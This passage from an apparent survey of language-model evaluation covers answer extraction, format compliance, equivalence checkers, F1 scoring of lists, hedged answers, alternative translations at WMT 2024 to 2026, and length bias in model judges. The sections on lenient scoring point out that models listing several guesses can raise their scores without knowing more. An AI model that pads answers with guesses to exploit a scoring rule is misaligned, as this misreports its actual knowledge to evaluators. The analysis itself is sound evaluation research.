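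Some comparisons change the prompt as well as the extractor. On one civics subject, Huang and colleagues scored the same model at 20.8 percent with pattern matching and 93.9 percent with `\boxed{}`. For pattern matching, they gave the model only the question. It often kept writing after its answer, and the program once extracted "W", which was not an option. For `\boxed{}`, the prompt included an instruction to end with a boxed letter. The 73-point gap therefore combines the effects of better extraction and better instructions.

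### A simple model of the error

A formula can show how extraction reverses the order of two models:

observed score = *a*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*]

Here *a* is the model's true accuracy, *c* is the share of its replies that follow the requested format, and *r* is the chance that the extractor recovers a correct answer from a reply that does not. Correct replies in the requested format make up *ac* of the total, and all of them are scored as correct. Correct replies in another format make up *a*(1 − *c*), and a fraction *r* of them are scored as correct.

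Suppose the extractor recovers half of the correct answers in non-compliant replies, so *r* = 0.5.

| | True accuracy *a* | Compliance *c* | Calculation | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) | 72% |
| Second model | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.78 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) | 77% |

The first model is 7 points more accurate but scores 5 points lower. It would score higher only if *r* were above about 0.71. The example uses the same *r* for both models, although one model's non-compliant replies may be easier to read than another's.

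In OpenTWBench, the `\boxed{}` rule gives no credit for an answer outside the box, so *r* is zero. A Taiwanese model, Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, boxed its answer on 32.2 percent of examination questions and scored 16.5 percent. The formula gives an estimated true accuracy of 16.5 ÷ 32.2, or about 51 percent. When Huang and colleagues used pattern matching on the same replies, the model scored 47.9 percent. On their test of everyday knowledge, the formula gives 58 percent and pattern matching gave 55.4 percent. The two methods agree well, although pattern matching also makes errors.

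The formula assumes that the extractor reads every compliant reply correctly, which was not true of Gemma's wordy answers about passages. It also assumes that the extractor never takes a correct answer from a wrong reply by luck. If *g* is the chance of such a lucky match in a wrong, non-compliant reply, the observed score rises by (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*g*. For the first model above, a *g* of 0.1 adds less than half a point. For a model with 30 percent accuracy and 30 percent compliance, a *g* of 0.25, the rate for guessing among four options, adds 12 points.

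In Verma's run with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the reasoning used up the whole 256-token limit and the average answer length was zero, yet accuracy was 8.4 percent. The extractor presumably took numbers from the unfinished reasoning, and some of them may have been intermediate values that matched the correct answer.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that accuracy and compliance are independent, since hard questions can lower both. In OpenTWBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 97 to 98 percent on clinical medicine but only 43 to 50 percent on a group of law subjects, where the program could read 64 to 75 percent of its replies. On one law subject that the researchers examined, the model often went back and forth between interpretations until it reached the token limit. Dividing its law score by its compliance would overstate its accuracy, because many of the missing answers would probably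 have been wrong.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a related pattern in replies that were shorter than requested. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small vision model, was supposed to answer questions about videos with "Answer:" and a letter, but 22 to 63 percent of its replies, depending on the benchmark, were just a letter. These replies were 6.8 to 16.7 points less accurate than the compliant ones on two of the three benchmarks, and they favoured option A on all three. Keeping only the compliant replies would have hidden this bias.

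An evaluator can estimate *r* by comparing a model's overall score with its score on compliant replies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report both scores for their fine-tuned Qwen model.

| | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without the requested line | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Accuracy, all replies | 83.3% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, replies with the line | 95.8% | 78.8% |
| Implied accuracy, replies without the line | 27% | 66% |
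| Implied *r* | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three, and *r* also assumes that the model was equally accurate with and without the line. The commonsense questions were multiple-choice, so lucky matches probably raise their *r*. Replies that ended before the model had solved the problem would lower *r* for mathematics. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that an extractor's *r* on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its *r* on another.

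### Reading the requested line first

The simplest remedy is to look for the answer where the prompt asked for it, and to search elsewhere only if the answer isn't there. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) does this for mathematics. Its extractor first looks for the requested marker, then for boxed expressions, numbers and concluding phrases. It records wrong answers and extraction failures separately, so readers can see how much of a low score might come from formatting.

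The extraction rule has to match the prompt, but sometimes it doesn't. In one cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the prompt requests the answer on the final line, but the extractor takes the last match from anywhere in the reply.

Requiring a final-answer marker also reduces false positives, which are wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested checkers on 120 wrong mathematics answers. A checker that took the first number in each reply accepted 100 of them. If the correct answer is 18, for example, such a checker would accept a reply that begins "18 looks right, but" and settles on 20. Requiring a marker reduced the false positives to 28, and a stricter rule for reading the number reduced them to zero. The researchers built these cases to expose weaknesses, so the rates do not show how often a checker would accept wrong answers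 in ordinary replies.

A fallback search can be unfair if some models need it much more than others. Until October 14, 2026, the public OpenTWBench ranking used the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise took a leading letter or any option letter in the text. A model that boxed its answers on only 6 percent of exam items ranked two places above one that did so on 95 percent. The fallback gave the first model many chances to match the correct answer by luck, while the second was usually scored on its boxed letter alone. Huang and colleagues now rank models by the boxed answer alone and print the lenient score beside it.

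Another option is to accept an answer only when the extractor finds exactly one candidate, as *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) does in one of its extraction modes. For "It isn't A, it's B", the extractor then returns no answer instead of a wrong one. This produces more missing answers, and the evaluator still has to decide how to count them.

Strict patterns can fail to extract answers from many replies. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to give an answer and state their confidence in it. On average, the researchers dropped 17 percent of replies because the program could not extract the answer, the confidence, or both. Some of these replies had correct content but never stated the answer explicitly.

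A well-tested series of patterns can extract answers much more reliably. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its extractor succeeded on 98.7 percent of 500 hand-checked replies from different models and tasks, with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent. Contradictory answers caused 47 percent of the failures, and answers without a clear marker in replies thousands of tokens long caused 31 percent. The rest came from faulty output such as endlessly repeated characters. The tasks were basic mathematics, and most replies contained a boxed answer, so the same patterns might do worse elsewhere.

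### Mathematical equivalence checkers

After finding an answer, the program has to compare it with the reference. "0.5", "1/2" and `\frac{1}{2}` are the same number but different strings. An equivalence checker converts both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, for example by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. Two common tools are Math-Verify, from Hugging Face, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

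These checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such tools, reports that rule-based mathematics checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93. If a model solved 800 of 1,000 problems, such a checker would credit it with 688 to 744. On general science questions, recall is only 0.35 to 0.58.

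In one audit covered by the review, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected replies were correct. The checker most often rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The share of all correct replies that it rejected could be much lower.

The same audit found false positives in a series of checks, which accepted an answer that was off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

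A checker's settings affect which correct answers it rejects. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote answers without changing their value and counted how many each checker rejected. When only the white space differed, Math-Verify rejected 50.0 percent with one setting and 37.2 percent with another, while a simple text clean-up rejected 4.4 percent. For rewrites involving square roots, the clean-up rejected 35.1 percent and the second Math-Verify setting only 0.2 percent. A third method, based on SymPy, could parse only 87.3 percent of the answers but made no mistakes on those. The rewritten answers may differ from what models usually write, so these rates are more useful for finding weak points than for correcting a benchmark score.

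A checker also has to handle the number conventions of the language it is reading. In Greek, "114.200" means 114,200, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scorer read it as 114.2. The scorer also removed commas, so it would read "3,5", the Greek form of 3.5, as 35. The first problem affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers and would be easy to miss in English-only tests.

### Models as extractors and verifiers

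A language model used as an extractor can find answers that fixed patterns miss. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to extract answers as JSON. In a task about walking routes, for instance, the model received a list of possible places and had to return the ones that appeared in the reply, in the order given. A human check of the extractor gave a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

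Long replies can still mislead a model used to extract answers, especially if they contain more than one version of the answer. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked a model's extraction on 100 replies and estimated its accuracy at 98 to 99 percent. In the one clear error, the reply changed part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. Three other flagged replies contradicted themselves, so even a person could not have been sure which answer to take.

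An extractor that is also given the question might return its own solution instead of the answer in the reply. Evaluators can test for this by including replies with obviously wrong answers and checking that the extractor returns those answers unchanged.

A verifier decides whether a reply agrees with the reference answer without first extracting an answer from the reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small verifier, with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples. Each example contained a question, a reply and a reference answer, and a much larger model had labelled the reply right or wrong. The table shows how often three methods agreed with the larger model's labels. The combined method uses the verifier only when the patterns find no answer.

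| Task | Patterns | Patterns, then verifier | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The combined method closed less than half of the gap in every row, so most of the errors the verifier could fix were in replies where the patterns had found an answer. A fallback that runs only when the patterns find no answer can't correct those errors.

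The verifier also worked on replies to prompts that requested no particular format, even though its training data contained only replies to prompts that requested one. It agreed with the labels on 94.0 percent of multiple-choice replies, 84.3 percent of answers from a passage and 93.1 percent of mathematics replies.

These figures measure agreement with the model that supplied the training labels, so the verifier may have learned that model's mistakes. People who checked 3,212 of the labels agreed with 97.5 percent of them. Wordy replies with several intermediate steps or partial answers accounted for 22 percent of the disagreements. The researchers' correction for label errors, which assumes that these errors are unrelated to the verifier's, lowers the multiple-choice figure from 97.7 to about 95.3 percent and the figure for patterns from 88.8 to about 86.9 percent.

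Evaluators can also correct a score for the errors that remain. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* uses prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic results for all replies with human labels for some of them. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the automatic score from the human score on the labeled replies, then adds the difference to the automatic score for all replies. Suppose the automatic score is 80 percent over 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 300, the program marks 79 percent right and people mark 82 percent right. The corrected score is 80 + 3 = 83 percent, with a margin of error that reflects the small sample. Each model needs its own sample, because a correction based on replies like "B" would not suit a model that writes three paragraphs.

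## Extra items and alternative answers

An extra country in a list of countries, or a second translation, is harder for an extractor to remove than a greeting because it looks like an answer. The extractor would have to choose which of the model's answers to accept. Most evaluators leave the extra answer in, so its effect on the score depends on the scoring rule.

### Lists with too many items

Suppose a question asks for the three Baltic states, and a model lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. For lists, as for words, precision is the share of the reply's items that are correct, recall is the share of the reference's items that the reply includes, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

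Exact set match is stricter, giving 1 if the reply and the reference contain the same items in any order and 0 otherwise. The five-country reply has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/3, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75.

| Reply | Exact set match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three, Finland, Poland | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
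| Estonia, Latvia | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Finland | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

F1 puts the reply that leaves out Lithuania above the one that adds two wrong countries. A person who plans to check the list might prefer the opposite order, since deleting a wrong country is easier than noticing a missing one. An evaluator can give recall more weight with a more general formula:

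F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. With β = 2, the five-country reply scores 0.88 and the two-country reply 0.71.

These measures assume that the reference contains every correct item. If the question is "Name three members of the European Union", any three of the 27 are correct. A scorer with only France, Germany and Italy in its reference would mark Spain as wrong. It should check each item against all 27 members and count the items separately. A reply with five real members then has no factual errors but still fails to give the requested number.

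Cutting the list to the requested length doesn't solve the problem. If the model had put Finland first, keeping the first three items would have removed Lithuania.

Extra items also cause problems when there is no reference answer. *LL-INSTRUCT* (Ghosh and Chan, 2024) compared seven models at writing material for English tests and rated their outputs by hand. One common formatting error was a numbered list where the instruction asked for a single item. It came mostly from the base version of Llama-3 8B, which had no instruction tuning. Each item might be usable, but a person has to choose one before it can go into a test. The ratings ignored excess length unless it made the output unusable, so they don't show how often models gave extra items.

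### Token overlap

Many question-answering benchmarks apply F1 to words instead of list items. Their clean-up step usually removes punctuation, capitals and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the reference is "Jupiter" and the reply is "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter", eight words remain and one matches. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/9, or about 0.22.

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "Pacific Ocean", the reply "Atlantic Ocean" matches one of two words and gets an F1 of 0.50, more than twice the score of the correct sentence about Jupiter. Token F1 is therefore a poor guide to correctness when models differ in how much they write around the answer.

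### Why listing guesses can pay

Recall alone has the opposite fault, because it does not penalize extra items. A reply that named 50 countries, including the three Baltic states, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.06. A rule that accepts any reply containing the reference answer has the same weakness.

The size of the advantage depends on the model's confidence. For example, on a question with a one-word answer, a model's three best guesses might have a 40, 30 and 20 percent chance of being right. The table gives the expected score, out of 100, for a reply that consists only of guesses.

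| Scoring rule | One guess | Two guesses | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Token F1 | 40 | 47 | 45 |
| Exact match | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the model's score more than doubles even though its knowledge is the same. Token F1 reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. When one of *k* one-word guesses is right, F1 is 2 ÷ (*k* + 1), so a second guess raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be right as the first. Exact match removes the incentive to add guesses, but it also scores "It's Jupiter" as zero.

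Models sometimes reply with lists of guesses when they are uncertain, as in the study of verbosity compensation. An evaluator who uses a lenient rule to avoid punishing explanations may therefore reward uncertain answers.

### Hedged answers in factuality tests

In SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, a reply can include an explanation but not an alternative that contradicts the reference answer. A judge grades a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. A reply that neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

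For the question "Who wrote *1984*?", the reply "George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair" is correct despite the extra fact. "George Orwell, or possibly Aldous Huxley" is incorrect, although it contains the right name, and "I'm not sure" counts as "not attempted". SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version that Google researchers released in 2025, has cleaner questions and revised judge instructions but keeps the three grades.

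SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered, the shares are 0.40 and 0.67, and the F-score is 0.50. Guessing on one more question raises the score on average if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, here 25 percent. The test therefore still encourages some guessing, but it gives no credit for putting two guesses in one reply.

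Grading a whole biography as right or wrong would be too crude, so tests of longer answers usually split them into short claims. FActScore, from 2023, reports the share of claims that a reference source supports. This is a form of precision, and it favours a model that states a few safe facts and stops. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators added a form of recall, based on the number of supported facts, *K*, that a reader would want:

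recall at *K* = min(1, supported facts ÷ *K*)

F1 at *K* combines this recall with precision. When *K* is 10, a reply with 8 supported facts and 2 unsupported ones has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.8. A reply with 20 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, which gives the same score. After the tenth supported fact, more true statements can raise the score only by raising precision. The method also discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, so a true digression does not raise the score.

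Hedges are harder to split into claims. If a woman was born in Lyon, "She was born in Paris or Lyon" is true as one claim, and its precision is 100 percent. If the program splits it into "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Lyon", the first claim is false and the precision falls to 50 percent.

### Alternative translations at WMT 2024

WMT is a yearly conference on machine translation. In its main competition, many systems translate the same new texts, and the organisers rank the results. Traditional translation systems return one translation, but language models may return two with advice on when to use each, or explain why they won't translate the text.

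In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how this affected the 2024 rankings, using the published outputs of eight general-purpose models in eight languages. The organisers' prompt gave three worked examples, each with a single translation, but did not tell the models to return only the translation. A second translation therefore departed from the examples but did not break an explicit limit.

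The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label three behaviours: refusing to translate, offering several translations, and adding comments. About 90 percent of the labelled cases they checked by hand were correct, but that check gives little indication of how many cases Gemini missed. Gemini was also one of the eight models under study.

| Model | Unrequested text and refusals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Most frequent of the eight; refusals and commentary, slightly more commentary |
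| Mistral Large | Moderate; a similar mix |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Moderate; mainly refusals |
| Llama-3-70B, Command R+, Phi-3 Medium | Fairly low, but variable between languages |
| GPT-4, Aya 23 | Almost none |

"Commentary" in the table includes alternative translations. Refusals were the most common behaviour overall, and 68 percent of them involved social media posts. Claude refused mainly because of possible harm or copyright, while Gemini and Mistral refused to translate material such as web addresses and code. Unlike an extra translation, a refusal leaves the evaluator with no translation to score. Some models, including Phi-3 and Aya 23, sometimes returned nothing.

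Among the replies with commentary, 83 percent offered more than one translation. The main cause was a short source text without enough context. For "more miniature stuff", Gemini gave two German versions, "mehr Miniaturkram" and "mehr Miniatursachen", with a note that the first was more colloquial. Mistral translated a message of congratulation into Russian twice, once with the informal word for "you" and once with the formal one. English uses the same word for both, so the correct choice was not clear from the source text.

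The other replies each gave one translation with a note. Claude translated a remark about a $699 product into German and changed the dollar sign to a euro sign without changing the number. Without its note about the change, the translation would have been misleading, but keeping the dollar sign would have made the note unnecessary. Command R+ put a note about Cerberus, the dog in Greek mythology, in the middle of a Chinese sentence, so keeping only the first line of the reply would not remove it.

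### What happened to the rankings

Briakou and colleagues then removed every source text for which any of the eight models had refused, offered alternatives or added comments. This removed 5 to 13 percent of the texts, depending on the language. They scored the translations with MetricX-23, a trained model that estimates the severity of translation errors on a scale from 0 to 25, where lower is better. They grouped models whose scores did not differ significantly.

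Gemini was in the top group for 2 of the 8 languages on the full test and for 6 on the reduced test. The table compares it with GPT-4, which almost never added text. The last two columns are calculated from the others and are approximate.

| Language | Texts removed | Gemini, all → kept | GPT-4, all → kept | Gemini, removed texts | GPT-4, removed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8% | 2.31 → 2.00 | 2.37 → 2.38 | 6 | 2 |
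| German | 5% | 1.57 → 1.31 | 1.45 → 1.44 | 7 | 2 |
| Russian | 7% | 2.49 → 1.97 | 2.45 → 2.42 | 9 | 3 |
| Ukrainian | 10% | 2.68 → 1.94 | 2.43 → 2.47 | 9 | 2 |
| Japanese | 9% | 2.10 → 1.53 | 1.92 → 1.88 | 8 | 2 |
| Czech | 13% | 2.73 → 1.71 | 2.34 → 2.36 | 10 | 2 |
| Spanish | 10% | 2.84 → 1.96 | 2.07 → 2.00 | 11 | 3 |
| Hindi | 10% | 1.98 → 1.64 | 2.61 → 2.53 | 5 | 3 |

Removing texts changes the test, so a model's score could improve simply because the remaining texts are easier. This effect was probably small, because GPT-4's score changed by at most 0.08 in any language. The removed texts were therefore not much harder for a model that simply translated them, and Gemini's high error scores on those texts must come mostly from how it replied to them.

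The second ranking isn't necessarily fair either, because the researchers chose which texts to remove by looking at the models' replies. This erased the most failures for the models that refused most often, though a reader who wanted a translation would count a refusal as a failure. Gemini may also have offered alternatives where it was least confident, in which case the reduced test leaves out texts that it would have translated less well. The removed texts also included many short social media posts, which are a normal part of what people translate.

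The study doesn't separate the effects of refusals and alternatives either. An evaluator could separate them by keeping every text, scoring only the first translation in each reply, and counting refusals separately. If Gemini's error scores then fell to about their level on the reduced test, the extra text would have caused the high scores. If they stayed high, the cause would be refusals or poor translations.

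### How human annotators marked the extra text

Human evaluation had a similar problem. For German and Spanish, professional annotators had marked the errors in translations from seven of the models, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Each error gets a category and a severity, and more severe errors add more penalty points.

| Model | German, all → kept | Spanish, all → kept |
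|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 → 1.36 | 0.39 → 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 → 1.56 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 → 1.59 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 → 1.82 | 0.26 → 0.21 |
| Command R+ | 2.01 → 2.02 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Aya 23 | 3.09 → 3.10 | 1.52 → 1.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.62 → 3.53 | 0.52 → 0.51 |

In German, Gemini went from the fourth-lowest penalty to the lowest, and Gemini and Claude moved from the second group to the first. In Spanish, Gemini moved from the third group to the second, and GPT-4 stayed ahead. The human results therefore support the same conclusion about Gemini, but more weakly for Spanish.

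The annotators had no category for a reply with two translations. They most often marked the extra text as an addition, an omission or a "non-translation", and the penalties for these categories ranged from 5 to 25 points. Two annotators who agreed about what was wrong could therefore give very different scores. A rule for such replies would have made the scores more consistent, whether or not it penalised alternatives.

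### WMT 2025 and 2026

Later competitions changed both the texts and the instructions. In 2025, the organisers gave models whole documents, divided where possible into segments of about 100 words (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A phrase like "more miniature stuff" is less ambiguous when the model can see the rest of the conversation.

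The organisers also checked whether each translated document had the wrong number of paragraphs or exceeded the token limit. If so, they had the model translate the document again one paragraph at a time (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). These checks would catch a second translation in a paragraph of its own, but not an alternative in brackets within a sentence.

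GPT-4.1 translated 97.1 percent of the material as whole documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for Claude 4 and 27.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't measure how often models added text, because a model could also fail by merging paragraphs or running out of space. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human evaluation. That doesn't show how much the new procedure helped, because it was a newer model evaluated on a different test.

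For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the automatic ranking relied only on chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with a reference. Its usual setting is β = 2, so extra text lowers the score less than it would lower F1. If a reply contains a perfect translation followed by an equally long alternative that shares nothing with the reference, precision is about 0.5 and recall is 1, which gives about 0.67 with F1 and 0.83 with β = 2.

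In the plans for the 2026 WMT competition (WMT, 2026), each text comes with additional instructions, and failing to follow them counts as a translation error. The instructions can specify a formal or informal voice, give a glossary, or require valid JSON or HTML. A model told to use the formal Russian "you" does not need to offer both formal and informal versions. The organisers also planned to have people compare translations directly and to rank almost all systems by human evaluation, without a preliminary automatic ranking.

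Some participating teams tried to prevent extra text themselves. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, told their models to provide "only one translation on the first line" and nothing after it. Their system still used alternatives internally. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a document eight times, revising the previous version each time. A judge then compared the candidates in pairs, and the team submitted only the winner.

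The judge in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) gave each output one score from 1 to 5 for following instructions and another for translation quality. The instruction score partly depended on whether the output contained only the translation. Separate scores let a reader distinguish an accurate translation with an unwanted note from a bad translation.

### Whether a second translation is a fault

When a user is writing to a Russian colleague, two versions with a short explanation can be better than one. The model has no information about how well the two know each other, and if it silently picks the informal version, the user may unknowingly offend the colleague. Briakou and colleagues point out that suppressing extra text makes evaluation fairer but doesn't reward helpful alternatives. They suggest evaluations that take context into account.

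Letting software choose for the reader is not a full substitute. Wu and colleagues tested their judge on sets of eight translations from different systems that people had already scored. The judge picked the highest-scoring translation for 20.2 percent of the Chinese texts and 36.0 percent of the Russian ones. This was better than the 12.5 percent expected from a random choice, but the judge's choice still usually differed from the human annotators'.

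However, the competition asked for one translation, and many uses have room for only one. A subtitle or a product page cannot show two versions and a paragraph about tone. Choosing between possible readings is also part of a translator's skill, so a model that leaves that choice to the user has done only part of the work. If evaluators scored each reply by its best alternative, models could score higher by offering more versions, just as they can by listing guesses when any reply containing the answer is accepted.

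Scoring the first translation avoids that incentive and still gives credit for a good translation when a note follows it. The evaluator can separately report how many replies contained more than one version. To find out whether the alternatives helped, people would have to judge them with a particular reader and purpose in mind. An automatic metric that compares the whole reply with one reference cannot do this.

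## Language model judges and the length of an answer

Unlike a string metric, a judge can assess whether the second of two translations in a reply helps. Evaluators adopted judges mainly for requests with no single right answer, such as a plan for a week in Lisbon. No list of references could cover every good plan, and paying people to compare plans is slow and expensive. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) points out that live human voting costs too much to guide model development, while a judge can compare hundreds of replies cheaply.

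A judge that reads the whole reply also reads any unrequested content in it. Length distorts judging if judges favour longer replies more than quality justifies and this changes which models appear better. The evidence that this happens is stronger for older judges than for the newest ones, which often give padded replies lower scores.

### How judges grade replies

In pairwise grading, the judge receives a question and two replies and answers "A", "B" or "tie". Some judges favour whichever reply comes first, so evaluators often ask twice with the order reversed. One method that Soumik (2026) tests in *Judging the Judges* keeps the verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie.

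AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the model's reply is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline compared with itself scores 50 percent.

A rubric breaks quality into criteria, which affect how a judge treats extra text. Under Soumik's rubric, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5 and gives a separate verdict. A paragraph of background may raise the scores for completeness and reasoning depth, and nothing in the rubric directly rewards brevity.

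Judges can also add unrequested content to their own output. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve judges for verdicts in a fixed format. Only 76.9 percent of the outputs followed it exactly, although the researchers' program recovered 90.5 percent of the verdicts. They counted the verdicts it missed as errors, so some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be extraction failures.

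A judge can appear much more accurate when ties are excluded. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of reply pairs that people have compared, and left out the pairs that people called ties. Five of their judges agreed with people on 82.5 to 84.3 percent of the remaining pairs. Soumik tested the same five models on MT-Bench with ties included and found agreement of only 58 to 66 percent. The prompts and samples also differed, but ties probably explain much of the gap. Excluding ties also removes the pairs whose replies differ least in quality, where length can most easily decide the verdict.

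### Tests that add filler

Soumik's filler test used 50 pairs of replies. A model expanded short replies with detail and elaboration but no new facts, so a judge should have called each pair a tie. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. If a judge picks the longer reply 30 times, picks the shorter one 10 times and calls a tie 10 times, its score is (30 − 10) ÷ 50 = +0.40.

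In a separate truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to about 182. The longer versions were more complete, so a good judge should have chosen them.

| Judge | Filler, plain prompt | Filler, step-by-step prompt | Filler, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
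| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

A judge that simply preferred longer answers would also pass the truncation test. The test is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude because they did not favour filler, so passing it shows that they could recognise missing content.

The sample has only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter reply only six more times than the longer one, which may be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer reply was not always the padded one.

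More elaborate prompts did not solve the problem. The combined prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent. But it also changed Claude's slight preference for shorter replies to a slight preference for longer ones. An evaluator who chose a prompt only by its overall agreement with people could make a judge more lenient towards padding without noticing.

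Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two judges from earlier years and five from 2026. Each of 500 mathematics and science questions came with two correct solutions, one clearer than the other. The researchers padded the less clear solution in one test and the clearer one in another, and told every judge to ignore length.

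A judge may change its verdict even when it sees the same pair twice. The researchers therefore sent each original pair twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by padding − share changed by repetition

They called a judge biased only if the excess was reliably above 5 percentage points. By this standard, all five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were biased against padding on the clearer solution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, rewarded padding. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in newer reward models.

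A test that pads only the worse reply would not detect a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias would choose the better reply and look accurate.

Marking down the padded solution may not be a fault. Both solutions were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces, so in some pairs the padded solution may have become the worse one. Only human judgements of the same pairs could settle this.

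Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts. They tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.0103. With that many comparisons, sampling error is about 0.02, so the differences between judges could be due to chance. A judge could also have a correlation near zero if it rewarded useful detail in some pairs and penalized padding in others. The researchers used a single prompt template and warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

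### Judges compared with people

A judge that often chooses longer replies may be choosing better ones. Mikhailov and colleagues used people's choices as the standard. Annotators and twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, the judges favoured the longer reply in 64.9 percent of comparisons and people in 60.2 percent. Measured from an even split, people's preference for length was about two-thirds as strong as the judges'.

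The difference between judges and people was concentrated in pairs of very unequal length. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it for overall quality 9.1 percentage points more often than people did, but when the lengths differed by less than 25 percent, they favoured the longer reply 0.2 points less often. When people rated a pair as a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7 percent of the time.

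These results only partly match those of the filler test. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured length in both, and in PRIMEAPE its preference for longer replies exceeded people's by 9.9 points. But that gap was only 2.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often chose filler, and 6.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4, which did not. Real replies differ in more than padding, and a judge may reward additional content without rewarding filler.

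The bias also varied by language.

| Language | People favoured the longer reply | Judges favoured the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% |
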